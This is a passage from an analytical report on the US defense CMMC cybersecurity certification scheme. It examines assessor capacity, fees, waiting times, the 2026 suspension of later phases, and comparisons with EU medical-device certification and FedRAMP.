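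Work seems to have been unevenly spread among C3PAOs. In May 2026, Redspin, one of the first C3PAOs, told Host that its next opening was around November. In the same month, Summit 7 said other C3PAOs were publicly advertising open dates. Redspin also said it had completed over 1,000 assessments, while the average C3PAO had issued about 12 certificates. Redspin's total probably includes other kinds of assessment, so it doesn't measure market share, but the company was clearly much busier than most.

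Contractors may also book before they are ready. Redspin's Thomas Graham told Host that booking six to ten months ahead is normal, and that firms use the time to finish documents, check their safeguards and practice interviews. Secureframe estimates that most contractors need six to nine months to prepare. A contractor who books in May for a November assessment may therefore have wanted the later date.

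Some of these contractors still aren't ready when the date arrives. Before the formal assessment, a C3PAO checks whether the firm is prepared. Summit 7 reports, citing several C3PAOs, that 25 to 40 percent of firms fail this readiness review and their assessments never start. UCF Incubator's *CMMC Readiness Gap Delays Certification for 50 Percent of Defense Contractors* reports that a cybersecurity company's research also found that most delays occur at this stage.

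If a C3PAO can't fill the empty slot at short notice, that capacity is lost. Suppose C3PAOs had filled all 405 of their estimated slots for June, and 25 to 40 percent of the firms had then failed the readiness review. Between 243 and 304 assessments would have gone ahead. The actual number of certifications, 279, is near the middle of that range, so C3PAOs could have had full schedules despite the low output. This doesn't prove that they did, because they may refill many of the slots and the figure of 405 is uncertain.

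Finally, assessors may be busy with other work. ISI Defense says unprepared contractors push assessors into advisory work and practice assessments, which leaves less time for real ones. KLC Consulting, for example, sells practice assessments bundled with certification. If a practice assessment takes as long as a real one, a team that does both for every client can certify only half as many firms.

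This makes readiness and capacity hard to separate. If contractors were better prepared, C3PAOs would lose fewer slots and assessors would spend less time on practice runs, so the same workforce could certify more firms. More firms would also join the queue. In 2026 the added capacity might have been enough to handle the added demand. It could not be enough at full scale, because 1,013 assessors could complete only 38 percent of the assessments required each year, even if all of them were active and no slots were lost.

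### Whether growth can close the gap

The number of assessors would have to grow to about five times its June 2026 level to reach 5,300, or 2.6 times to reach 2,700. It grew by 60 percent in six months, from 633 in December 2025 to 1,013 in June 2026. If it kept growing by 60 percent every six months, it would reach 5,300 in less than two years.

That projection is fragile because growth was so uneven. Summit 7 counted 766 assessors in April, so about two-thirds of the six-month increase came in the last two months. The professional association ISACA took over certifying assessors on April 1, so the jump may reflect a one-time clearing of paperwork or a change in counting method rather than a lasting increase in the rate of training. The table shows how much the results depend on the growth rate, starting from 1,013 assessors in June 2026.

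| Growth in the number of assessors | Reaches 2,700 | Reaches 5,300 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent every six months (December to June) | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 33 percent every six months (December to April) | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 63 more each month (December to June, as a fixed number) | September 2028 | Early 2032 |

Growth of 60 percent every six months would soon be limited by the supply of certified professionals, because only they can become assessors. Their number rose from 1,339 in December 2025 to just over 2,000 in August 2026, more slowly than the number of assessors. At that growth rate, there would be about 5,300 professionals in spring 2028, including those who had already become assessors. The fastest projection would require practically all of them to be assessors.

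The Cyber AB (2026) expected there to be enough C3PAOs and assessors by the end of 2028, when fewer would be needed than at full scale. DoD's complete forecast, which KLC Consulting reproduces, has 16,610 firms seeking certification for the first time in year 4, which would have begun in November 2028. That is slightly fewer than the extrapolated 17,200. Adding the 517 firms from year 1 that would be due for renewal gives about 17,100 assessments, which would take about 3,600 assessors if half were active, or 1,800 if all were.

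If the workforce grew by 63 people a month, it would reach about 2,900 by the end of 2028. The Cyber AB's claim would then hold if at least about 60 percent of assessors were active. That share is higher than Summit 7 or Secureframe assumes, but it is plausible because plenty of paid assessment work would give consultants a reason to switch to assessing.

However, enough assessors for 2028 would not be enough for later years. DoD's forecasts for the seven years add up to exactly 76,598, so they count each firm once and leave out renewals. With renewals included, and every firm renewing on time, demand would reach about 32,100 assessments in year 7, compared with the 16,610 that Summit 7 treats as a mature scheme's annual need. Meeting that peak would take about 6,700 assessors if half were active, or 3,300 if all were.

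These growth rates all predate the suspension. MeriTalk reports that in September 2026 DoD told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from contracts. This takes away the main reason to train as an assessor. The Cyber AB had warned in August that C3PAOs and assessors would not survive another long interruption without assurances that existing certificates would keep their value and that assessments could continue.

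When DoD scaled back the first version of CMMC in November 2021, an official suggested that as few as 40,000 companies might need an assessment, down from an initial projection of 300,000. The accreditation body's chief executive, Matthew Travis, told FedScoop that there might then be too little work for the assessors it was rushing to accredit.

Prime contractors could sustain some of the demand. MeriTalk reports that only 23.3 percent of prime contractors in Redspin's summer 2026 survey said they were relaxing their certification requirements for subcontractors, while 39.5 percent were still deciding. But 20.3 percent of all respondents had paused their spending on certification. If assessors leave for other work in the meantime, a restarted mandate would begin with fewer than June's 1,013.

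## Reading prices and waiting times for signs of scarcity

Prices and waiting times are a way to look for a shortage of assessors without guessing how many are active. When contractors compete for too few assessors, fees should rise, waits should lengthen, or both. But the most widely quoted cost figures include much more than the assessor's fee, and most reports of waiting times come from companies that sell CMMC services.

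### What the published cost figures include

A contractor that needs a Level 2 certificate faces three costs:

- The assessor's fee is what the contractor pays the C3PAO.
- Preparation is the staff time and consulting it needs to assemble evidence and take part in the assessment.
- Security work is whatever it takes to meet the 110 requirements, such as buying new software or building a separate network for CUI.

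A shortage of assessors mainly affects the assessment fee. CSIS notes that some critics of CMMC confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the security standard.

| Figure | Source | Fee | Preparation | Security work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31,234 | DoD estimate for a small firm, Federal Register | Yes | No | No |
| $101,752 | DoD estimate for a small firm, Federal Register | Yes | Yes | No |
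| $112,345 | DoD estimate for a larger firm, Federal Register | Yes | Yes | No |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | PreVeil | Yes | No | No |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | A consultant quoted by Host | Yes | Consulting only | No |
| Just under $200,000 | Quote to a five-person firm, MeriTalk | Yes | Yes | Fixes needed to pass |
| Up to $593,800 | Small Business Administration | Yes | Yes | Apparently |

DoD explains in the Federal Register that it left security work out of its cost estimate because contractors with CUI should have met the requirements by the end of 2017. That makes sense for estimating what the new rule adds, but a firm that never met the requirements still has to pay for the work.

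Even in DoD's estimate, the fee is less than a third of a small firm's cost. DoD assumes the firm also pays an outside IT provider about $45,800 for 176 hours of work, and that one of its directors spends 122 hours on the assessment. For a larger firm, DoD expects the fee to be two-thirds higher but the total to be only 10 percent higher, because the larger firm can use its own IT staff at $36 to $97 an hour instead of paying a provider $260 an hour.

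PreVeil sells encrypted email and file storage to small defense contractors, and gave its figures in response to DoD's request for comments in summer 2026. It has a reason to present the assessor's fee as the main remaining problem, because it wants DoD to let small firms assess themselves and sells software that replaces consultants. It says its proposals would cut costs from $80,000–$130,000 to $10,000–$15,000 a year. The higher range appears to include a year of software, a full set of documents and the full price of an assessment, although a firm pays for an assessment only once every three years.

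The largest figure comes from the US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026), which says total compliance costs "can reach" about $593,800 for a small firm that needs a third-party assessment. The figure is therefore closer to a worst case than an average. SBA's figure for a small firm that can assess itself is $388,600, so even by its estimate, almost two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor.

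The gap between SBA's two figures is $205,200, while the equivalent gap in DoD's estimates for small firms is about $67,500. A fee of $30,000 to $50,000 can't explain most of SBA's gap, so SBA may be assuming that firms needing outside certification also have more to secure. If a shortage doubled a $50,000 fee, SBA's total would rise by only about 8 percent, so the total is a poor guide to whether assessors are scarce.

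Lyndon Lattie, chief executive of SmartCert, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 about a quote of just under $200,000 for a five-person company, or nearly $40,000 per person, according to MeriTalk. The quote covered preparation, the assessor and any fixes needed to pass, so again we can't tell how much of it was the assessor's fee.

### How scarcity would raise the fee

Training assessors takes time, so the number of assessments C3PAOs can do in a given month is nearly fixed. Suppose they can do 100, each costs them $30,000 to deliver, and 120 firms want one. C3PAOs can raise their fees until 20 firms drop out or postpone. If that takes a fee of $45,000, the remaining 100 firms each pay a scarcity premium of $15,000 on top of what the work costs.

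A mandate can make the premium large, because a firm with valuable defense contracts will pay a great deal before it gives them up. The premium should attract new assessors and then shrink as they arrive.

A fee can also be high because the work itself is expensive. The rules require a full team and a check of all 320 objectives even for a client with five employees. PreVeil argues that these rules set a price no competitor can undercut. It also complains that assessors recheck its software from scratch for each new client, at hourly rates, although dozens of C3PAOs have already examined it. Adding assessors would reduce a scarcity premium but not these costs.

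Disagreement between assessors is another possible cause of high costs. PreVeil describes a firm that failed its assessment because an internet-connected camera watched the door of a room where the firm kept paper CUI in a locked cabinet. Firms that can't predict what an assessor will accept may buy more consulting and security products than they need. In comments collected by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, one company says that small contractors may pay for advice and then have to buy different advice when an assessor disagrees. These costs could arise even if there were plenty of assessors.

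### Testing for a scarcity premium

The best test would be to track the fee for the same kind of assessment from 2024 to 2026, when both the number of assessors and the demand for them grew quickly. If fees rose when assessors were busiest and fell as new ones arrived, that would be good evidence of a scarcity premium. If fees barely changed, the cost of the work would be the more likely explanation for their level.

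The figures in the table can't serve as such a series. DoD's $31,234 is a forecast made before the market existed, while PreVeil's range is one vendor's account of what small firms paid later. In early 2026, the SBA Office of Advocacy was still asking small businesses how much certification had cost them, in *Department of War Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2026), a notice for a March meeting. The office had earlier told DoD that its estimates were too low.

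A rougher test is to divide the fee by the hours of work. DoD assumed that a small firm's assessment takes 120 hours at $260.28 an hour, including overhead and profit. If it takes 120 hours, a $50,000 fee comes to $417 an hour, which would suggest a premium. But $50,000 would pay for 192 hours at DoD's rate, so if the assessment takes that long, there might be no premium.

The work could take even longer. An average assessment lasted roughly three weeks in March 2026. A team equivalent to 2.5 full-time people would put in 300 hours over that period if it worked on nothing else, so a $50,000 fee would come to only $167 an hour. Anyone looking for a premium in fees therefore needs data on hours as well.

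Several organizations nonetheless claim a shortage raises prices. The Coalition wrote in August 2026 that there were clearly too few C3PAOs, "driving up the cost for this certification," but its cover letter lists no fees. An interviewee told ExecutiveGov that assessors can charge premium prices because too few are available. SBA said that rushing certification would have increased assessment costs. *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, reports that DoD cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity" when it suspended the third-party phase.

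SBA's version of the argument exaggerates the shortage. It refers to "only about 100 approved assessors," but that is roughly the number of C3PAOs, which together had about 1,000 certified assessors. It also compares that number with more than 120,000 small businesses, some of which would have needed only a self-assessment.

A shortage of assessors plausibly raises fees, and DoD's 2024 rule lists the availability of C3PAOs among the factors that affect cost, but the effect has not been measured. Some evidence would be quicker to gather than a full series of fees. If a C3PAO charges more for an assessment slot next month than for one in six months, the difference shows what firms will pay to avoid waiting. Rising pay for assessors would be another sign, since C3PAOs short of staff would have to outbid one another.

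### Reported waiting times

The published reports of waiting times are anecdotes from individual companies, and half of those below come from sellers of assessments.

| Date | Report | Who made it | Sells assessments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, probably 2026 | Earliest slot in March, or October if postponed | IntelliGenesis, a firm seeking certification, to ExecutiveGov | No |
| January 2026 | Many C3PAOs full for 2026 | Coalfire Federal | Yes |
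| Spring 2026 | Taking bookings well into 2027 | KLC Consulting | Yes |
| May 2026 | Next opening around November | Redspin, to Host | Yes |
| May 2026 | Some C3PAOs advertising open dates | Summit 7 | No, but sells other CMMC services |
| May 2026 | "Not impossible" to get an assessment | Payam Pourkhomami of OSIbeyond, to Host | No |

Assessment firms benefit when contractors hurry to book, but a C3PAO with openings also wants contractors to know it is available. Redspin told Host that it disagreed with the perception of long waits, though its next opening was about six months away. It said earlier dates often become available as it hires more assessors.

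IntelliGenesis, the only buyer in the table, could get a slot in about two months, but if that assessment had been postponed, it would have had to wait another seven. The March slot may have been a gap left by another client. Either way, a firm in this position has a strong reason not to miss its date.

A wait for assessment delays a firm only once it is ready to be assessed. A six-month wait doesn't hold up a firm that needs that time to prepare, but one that is already prepared loses six months in which it could have bid for work. Pourkhomami told Host that companies need at least three months to get ready, and that he would be more concerned if waits reached 18 months. By his estimate, the two-month wait in January would not have delayed a firm that was only starting to prepare.

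A useful measure would therefore record, across all C3PAOs, when each firm was ready and when its assessment began. It would also need to include firms that gave up waiting, because their departure could otherwise make a queue look shorter.

Waits and fees are easier to interpret together. If waits are long and fees are steady, assessors may still be scarce. Fees might not have risen because C3PAOs agreed on them months earlier, or because they want clients to come back for renewal in three years. If fees are high but firms that are ready can get an assessment quickly, the cost of the work becomes a more likely explanation for the fees, although high fees could also have shortened the queue by driving firms away.

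### Rationing without raising the fee

A C3PAO with more requests than slots can also choose among its clients. It has good reason to prefer prepared ones, who are less likely to waste a slot, and it can use the readiness review to turn away the rest. It could also ask for a deposit that clients lose if they cancel late, which would discourage firms from booking dates they might not use.

None of these practices proves a shortage, because even a C3PAO with idle assessors would want to avoid wasted visits and unpaid bills. Terms that grew stricter would be better evidence, for instance if deposits rose or C3PAOs began turning away clients they would have accepted a year earlier.

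Because of these practices, scarcity can raise what a firm spends on preparation instead of the assessment fee. ExecutiveGov reports that one practice assessment cost $40,000, more than DoD's estimate of the fee for a real one. A firm that fails the real assessment has to pay for another, and may also have to wait for another slot. A longer queue means a longer wait, which gives firms more reason to buy a practice assessment first. Scarcity could then add $40,000 to a firm's costs without changing the C3PAO's advertised fee.

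Screening also favors firms that can afford help. A company with security staff or money for consultants can put together a convincing file sooner than a machine shop whose owner looks after the computers, so it would get an earlier slot even if the two protect CUI equally well.

### Who bears the cost

A company looking for its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems, training and an assessment before it can compete. If it doesn't win, it has no defense revenue to cover the expense. CSIS points out that this favors existing contractors whose networks already comply. A long wait adds to their advantage, because they can keep earning from their current contracts in the meantime.

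According to CSIS, firms on cost-reimbursement contracts may be able to charge allowable cybersecurity costs to the government. Firms on fixed-price contracts have to build the expense into future bids. Industry commenters asked DoD to state that reassessment and recertification costs would be reimbursable, but it declined. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon have grant programs that cover some CMMC costs.

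Pourkhomami told Host that the government will end up paying the cost, because contractors will include it in their bids. That is probably true on average, but only winning bidders recover it, and a small firm that raises its price may lose to a larger one that can spread the cost over more work.

DoD's estimate for a small firm is $104,670 over three years, including annual affirmations, or about $34,900 a year. That is 3.5 percent of revenue for a firm that earns $1 million a year from defense work. For a larger firm that earns $100 million, DoD's estimate is about $39,300 a year, or 0.04 percent. Trey Hodgkins, the consultant who gave Host the range of $50,000 to $100,000, was concerned about suppliers far down the chain that make a couple of parts for a tank and might have annual revenue of around $150,000. DoD's small-firm estimate would be 23 percent of that revenue.

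The $15,000 scarcity premium in the earlier example would cost such a supplier a tenth of its annual revenue, while the larger firm would hardly notice it. If the queue shortens because fees rise, the firms that drop out will tend to be those with the least defense revenue, however good their security is.

### Whether firms have left defense work

SBA says CMMC caused many firms to "leave or consider leaving" defense work, but it doesn't give a number, and a firm that considers leaving may well stay. In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, likewise says the requirements drive small businesses away. But she cites SBA's reports as part of her evidence, so her statement is not independent support for SBA's claim.

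Other evidence is about what might happen. DefenseScoop reports that DoD froze the requirements after government research suggested they would drive many businesses out of defense work. GAO also treats the departure of small firms only as a possibility. At the November hearing, Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, warned that companies doing specialized work such as heat treatment might be unable to meet the requirements. Her firm can't always avoid sending them CUI, because removing the sensitive parts of a drawing would also remove details they need. If they stopped taking defense work, Win-Tech might struggle to replace them.

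Firms may also be leaving for reasons unrelated to CMMC. Legis1 describes a June 2026 House hearing on a defense supplier base that was shrinking while budgets rose. Democratic members blamed canceled DoD contracts and cuts to SBA's workforce. A six-month lapse in a federal research program for small businesses had also frozen awards.

To measure CMMC's effect, researchers could compare departures among firms that handle CUI with departures among similar firms that don't. They would need data on subcontractors, which DoD doesn't track. They would also have to ask why firms left, because few contracts before the suspension required a C3PAO's certificate. A firm that left in early 2026 may have been reacting to a customer's demand or to a cost it expected later.

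## Phasing in a mandate: CMMC's timetable and its suspension in 2026

A government can phase in a certification mandate by applying it to a few contracts first and to the rest over several years. DoD planned to introduce CMMC in four phases between November 2025 and November 2028. In July 2026, during the first phase, it suspended the other three.

### What a phase-in is for

A phase-in spreads demand for assessments over time. The workforce of June 2026 could complete about 4,850 assessments a year. If DoD had required all 76,598 firms to hold a Level 2 certificate on the same day, that workforce would have needed almost 16 years to assess each firm once.

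It also gives assessors a reason to train before demand peaks. The months of training and vetting are easier to justify if there are some clients now and a date by which there will be many more.

These two purposes can conflict. A small first phase keeps the backlog short, but new assessors may find too little work and go back to their old jobs. A large first phase keeps them busy but may leave firms waiting for assessments.

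DoD required only self-assessments in Phase 1, so most firms that hired a C3PAO in the phase's first months were probably preparing for a later requirement or responding to a customer, though CSIS reports that some DoD program offices began asking for Level 2 assessments in 2026. Much of the C3PAOs' early income still depended on contractors believing that Phase 2 would start on time.

### The four phases

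The dates below come from a National Law Review summary of the 2025 contract rule. The last column is DoD's forecast of how many firms would seek a first certificate from a C3PAO in the year each phase began.

| Phase | Start | What it would add | First-time certifications forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, as a condition of winning a contract | 517 |
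| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Level 2 certification by a C3PAO, as a condition of winning a contract | 2,599 |
| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Level 2 certification before DoD extends an existing contract, and Level 3 for new contracts | About 8,700 |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | The full requirements in all covered contracts, including extensions | 16,610 |

Many defense contracts run for a base period, which the government can extend by exercising an option. Phase 2 would have affected firms competing for new contracts. A firm that already had a contract could generally have kept working without a certificate until Phase 3, when it would have needed one before DoD exercised its next option. Phase 3 would also have increased the work of DIBCAC, DoD's own assessment center.

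The forecast for Phase 2 is 3.4 percent of the 76,598 firms, and it could be accurate only if few contracts required a certificate at first. If every new contract involving defense CUI had required one from November 2026, tens of thousands of firms might have needed a certificate within a year, judging by DoD's higher total of 118,289 firms. Assessors can therefore learn little about demand from a mandate's dates unless the government also says how many contracts the mandate will cover at each stage.

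### From the July announcement to the November hearing

On July 13, 2026, DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, announced the suspension to a small group of reporters. According to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*, they issued two memos that put all pending and future milestones "in abeyance until further notice." The accompanying review had a 60-day limit, but the suspension had no end date.

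The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, attached to the second memo, allowed DoD offices to ask for self-assessments but not for C3PAO certifications or Level 3 assessments. Offices had to remove those requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts before the next option or at the next scheduled administrative change.

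Contractors still had to protect CUI and meet the same 110 security requirements. DoD said it would check compliance through self-assessments and some government-led assessments. A false score could still be expensive. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) describes a June settlement in which the company Logzone paid roughly $500,000 to resolve allegations that it had reported a nearly perfect score, which a DoD audit had found wildly inaccurate.

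The decision seems to have surprised the people who run the scheme. Davies said her office had not yet told the Cyber AB, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Neither she nor Duffey ruled out canceling CMMC altogether.

The 60-day review began on July 13, and its task force first met on July 16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that the task force included officials from several parts of DoD, the Small Business Administration (SBA) and the White House. Davies would not name the members but promised to publish the task force's report.

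DoD also asked industry for comments by August 14. It received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and held meetings around the country that drew more than 3,000 people. Davies said that over half of the respondents supported pausing the program and seeking some level of reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

That figure doesn't measure how many firms wanted to end outside assessment. Respondents chose to take part, and one response could represent many companies. Davies's summary also combines support for a pause with support for reform. The Cyber AB, for example, told DoD that it wanted reform but that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification."

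On September 3, before the review was due to end, DoD gave the suspension a firmer legal basis. John Tenaglia, who heads its contracting policy, issued a class deviation, an instruction to depart from the normal acquisition rules for a category of contracts. He told contracting officers to remove all requirements for third-party CMMC assessments. Washington Technology points out that the deviation is harder to reverse than a simple suspension.

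DoD may be able to revise the September memo again without much difficulty. Kiteworks' *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, a guide from a software vendor, identifies the memo as the third revision of an existing class deviation. DoD issued the first revision on June 29, so it had changed the document twice in about two months. The second revision, Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul* (2026), had already told contracting officers in July to work with program offices to remove or revise CMMC requirements. Permanent changes to CMMC would probably take much longer because they would require new regulations.

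DoD had also issued a class deviation a year earlier, in September 2025, to postpone a CMMC requirement that dated from a 2020 rule and was due to apply that October, according to *DOD issues class deviation to postpone CMMC requirement from 2020* (Friedman, 2025). The redesigned program took effect that November.

On September 9, two days before the 60-day review period ended, Davies said she wanted to move away from "point-in-time assessments" because security changes constantly. She also criticized CMMC for concentrating on data and neglecting the equipment that runs production lines. Both criticisms matter for assessor training, because a C3PAO's main product is an assessment at one point in time, and someone qualified to check an office network may not be able to judge the controls on a factory floor.

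Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems. Lyndon Lattie, whose company had received the quote of almost $200,000, testified at a House subcommittee hearing on November 18. He said the task force had found that clearer marking of CUI had the greatest potential to reduce the number of firms facing these costs, MeriTalk reports. Other witnesses also criticized unclear marking. By then, November 10 had passed without Phase 2 taking effect.

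If DoD follows that conclusion, a future mandate could cover far fewer than 76,598 firms. Someone deciding whether to train as an assessor would then need to know when the scheme will restart and how many firms it will still cover.

### How far assessor capacity figured in the decision

DoD's main stated reason for the suspension was the cost to small businesses. In its press release, the Department of War blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and cited SBA reports. CSIS also considers the impact on small businesses the principal reason.

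A shortage of assessors was a secondary but explicit reason for the suspension. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms*, Davies listed severe shortages of assessment capacity alongside costs and complicated timelines. At the July briefing, she said there were not enough assessors to complete the necessary evaluations by November, according to DoD's news article on the suspension. DefenseScoop reports that the comparison was between more than 100,000 companies and around 100 approved assessors.

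That comparison makes the shortage look much worse than it was. Like SBA's version, it seems to count C3PAOs rather than the people who work for them. Also, not all of the 100,000 companies needed a certificate by November 10. Phase 2 would have applied only to new contracts at first, and existing contractors would have had at least another year before their contract options depended on a certificate.

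The first year of Phase 2 looked manageable under DoD's forecast. The department expected 3,116 firms to seek certification in the first two years, ending in November 2027. By the end of June 2026, 1,717 already had certificates. If C3PAOs had kept up June's pace of 279 a month, about 2,900 firms would have had one by November 10, close to the number DoD had forecast for a year later. Even with half of the assessors inactive, the June workforce could complete nearly twice the 2,599 assessments forecast for the following year.

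However, the forecast had already proved too low for the first year, and the certified firms were not necessarily the ones that would bid on the first Phase 2 contracts. A program office might have found that none of its usual suppliers was certified, even though the industry as a whole was ahead of schedule. If program offices had included the requirement in most new contracts, demand would have exceeded capacity many times over. Davies could have been right about a shortage in late 2026, but the ratio of 100,000 to 100 doesn't establish it.

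DoD's choice of remedy also suggests that capacity was not the main concern. DoD reopened the whole design of the program and removed certification requirements from existing contracts, which reduced the demand that new assessors were counting on. If capacity had been the main concern, it could have delayed Phase 2 by a year and told assessors to keep training. In the first six of its seven questions to industry, as the Cyber AB reproduces them, DoD asked about costs, security controls, commercial tools, self-assessments and possible reforms, but not about how many assessments C3PAOs could complete.

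### Why waivers would not have solved the problem

DoD could also have kept the November date and excused some contracts from the requirement. In January 2025, it had authorized senior acquisition officials to waive CMMC assessments, and program officials told GAO that DoD could use these waivers if there were too few assessors. CSIS thinks going ahead with Phase 2 might have required many waivers to avoid disrupting DoD purchases.

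A waiver can help when one urgent contract has no certified bidder, but GAO objects that waivers do not address the cause of a shortage. Suppose C3PAOs can complete 100 assessments a month and 150 firms need one. If DoD waives the requirement for 50 of them, the queue stops growing for now. But those firms will still need certificates for later contracts, and C3PAOs will have gained no capacity.

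GAO also warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program's long-term viability and its purpose of verifying that contractors follow the rules. In the example, some of the other 100 firms might stop paying for assessments once they saw that competitors could win work without one. C3PAOs would then lose clients and have less reason to hire. Contractors that had already paid for certification would have borne an expense that their uncertified rivals avoided.

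Waivers would not have covered every firm waiting for an assessment either. GAO notes that, under its policy, DoD considered them inappropriate for contracts that can be performed only by cleared defense contractors, which are companies approved to handle classified information. Their subcontractors would still have needed the CMMC status that matched the information they received, even if no assessor was free.

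The suspension had much the same effect as a waiver for everyone. It removed the immediate risk that contracts would stall for lack of certified bidders, but it left the number of assessors unchanged and gave firms less reason to get certified. DoD also stopped granting individual waivers during the review, because its offices could no longer impose the requirements that a waiver would lift.

In March, four months before the suspension, DoD had accepted GAO's recommendation to assess and plan for outside risks such as a shortage of assessors. A useful plan would have set out what DoD would do at different levels of shortage. For example, it might have limited the requirement to the most sensitive contracts if the average wait passed six months, and widened it again as waits fell. Assessors and contractors would then have known in advance how the timetable might change.

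### Why each postponement makes the next build-up harder

Assessors have to invest before a mandate takes effect, but the government can postpone the mandate after they have invested. Suppose a company must spend $200,000 to become a C3PAO, and expects to earn $300,000 from assessments if the mandate goes ahead and nothing if it is cancelled. If the company is certain of the mandate, it expects a net gain of $100,000. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance of cancellation, its expected earnings fall to $180,000, so it would expect to lose $20,000 by investing.

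The government can't restore the company's confidence just by announcing a new date, because it had announced the old one too. If the mandate had a 50% chance of being cancelled, the company would need to earn $400,000 when it went ahead to break even on average. Doubts about the timetable can therefore raise assessment fees as well as reduce the number of assessors.

Investors have plenty of reason to doubt CMMC, given its history. DoD started recruiting private assessors in 2020 and announced a redesign in November 2021. It proposed the new program rule in December 2023 and completed it in October 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025). The contract rule that gave the program force took effect in November 2025, and DoD suspended the later phases eight months later. Someone who trained as an assessor in 2020 has waited six years, and a general requirement for outside assessment still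 has not taken effect.

The Cyber AB describes the earlier delay as a three-year pause in rulemaking. In August 2026, it warned DoD that without assurances about existing certificates and continued assessments, the scheme would "most surely not be able to endure another extensive hiatus." The Cyber AB depends on the program, so it has reason to emphasize the danger. The scheme survived the first pause, and the number of assessors more than tripled between February 2025 and August 2026. But people who invested during that recovery may be less willing to invest again.

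A C3PAO also has to keep paying during a pause to maintain its own security to the same standard as its clients. Unless DoD changes the 27-month deadline for accreditation, the C3PAO may have to pay for accreditation as well, at a time when it has few clients. A small C3PAO that relies on CMMC has fewer options than a company that certifies firms under several other schemes and can move its staff to those for a while.

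Early evidence suggests that demand did not collapse. Redspin surveyed defense contractors in summer 2026 and found that 78.2 percent were continuing toward certification or already had it, while 21.9 percent had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts, according to MeriTalk. If certifications fell by the same share from their June level, C3PAOs would issue about 218 a month and their utilization would drop from 69 to 54 percent. Many C3PAOs could probably survive that for a time.

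Redspin sells assessments, so it benefits if contractors believe their competitors are carrying on. Its 78.2 percent also includes firms that had already finished and so had no work left to slow down. A better measure of future demand would be the share of uncertified firms still planning to hire a C3PAO. The timing also matters, because a firm that expected a decision within weeks had little to gain from canceling its plans. Some of those firms may have reconsidered after the September memo.

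Subcontractors may also have carried on because nobody told them to stop. In the same survey, 76.6 percent said they had not heard from their prime contractor about the pause, and only 10.6 percent said their prime contractor had paused its requirements. Leaving out the prime contractors that were relaxing their requirements or still deciding, at most about 37 percent had decided to keep them. Demand from prime contractors could support C3PAOs through a short pause, but relying on it to justify training new assessors would be risky.

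A longer pause could do lasting damage. Suppose it lasts a year, nobody new trains, and a third of the 1,013 assessors leave. The scheme would restart with about 675. If the workforce then grew by 63 people a month, as it did in the first half of 2026, it would take more than five months to return to its earlier size and about 17 months to reach the 1,769 assessors the scheme would have had at the restart without the pause.

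DoD could not fix this by moving every deadline back one year, because the workforce would still be about five months behind. Firms that had put off certification might also all return at once, when the fewest assessors were available. A government that restarts a mandate after a pause should therefore extend deadlines by more than the length of the pause, or begin with a smaller group of firms.

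### A different kind of delay: medical devices in the EU

The European Union faced a similar shortage of assessors for medical devices. To sell most medium- and high-risk devices there, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organization that a national government has designated to assess them. Stricter rules took effect in May 2021, but devices with certificates under the old rules could generally stay on the market until May 2024.

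There were too few notified bodies to meet that deadline. By October 2022, they had received about 8,100 applications under the new rules and issued about 2,000 certificates. Around 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for lower-risk ones.

To qualify for the extension, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by September 2024. The extension therefore gave notified bodies several more years to do the work while committing manufacturers to hire them. DoD could have delayed Phase 2 on similar terms, for instance by letting a firm bid without a certificate if it had already booked an assessment.

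The EU could grant more time at less risk because most of the devices had already passed an outside assessment under the old rules, whereas many defense contractors have only ever assessed themselves. A booking would give a C3PAO some assurance of future work, but it would give DoD no evidence that the contractor was protecting CUI in the meantime.

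## Finding the slowest step: the FedRAMP review queue

In FedRAMP, unlike CMMC, the government reviews a service after a private assessor (3PAO) has assessed it. If those reviews are slower than the assessments, adding assessors won't get more services authorized.

Suppose 3PAOs can finish 20 cases a month and government reviewers can finish 8. The scheme authorizes 8 services a month, and the review queue grows by 12. After a year, 144 services are waiting, and a new arrival will wait 18 months. If the number of assessors then doubles and they finish 40 cases a month, the scheme still authorizes only 8, and the queue grows by 32 a month. Doubling the reviewers instead would raise output to 16 a month, and tripling them would raise it only to 20, because the assessors would then be the slowest step.

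The slowest step in a real scheme usually has a queue in front of it, and output rises when that step speeds up. FedRAMP provides evidence of both. Its queue for final review reached nearly 90 services and then disappeared within about a year.

### Hundreds of services, not tens of thousands of firms

FedRAMP is much smaller than CMMC. In July 2026, it sent a test message to the security contact for every certified service, 662 in total (FedRAMP, 2026). DoD expects more than 100 times as many firms to need CMMC Level 2 certification. But a FedRAMP case can be very large. Under the traditional process, the documents for one service could run to hundreds or thousands of pages (FedTech, *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?*, 2026).

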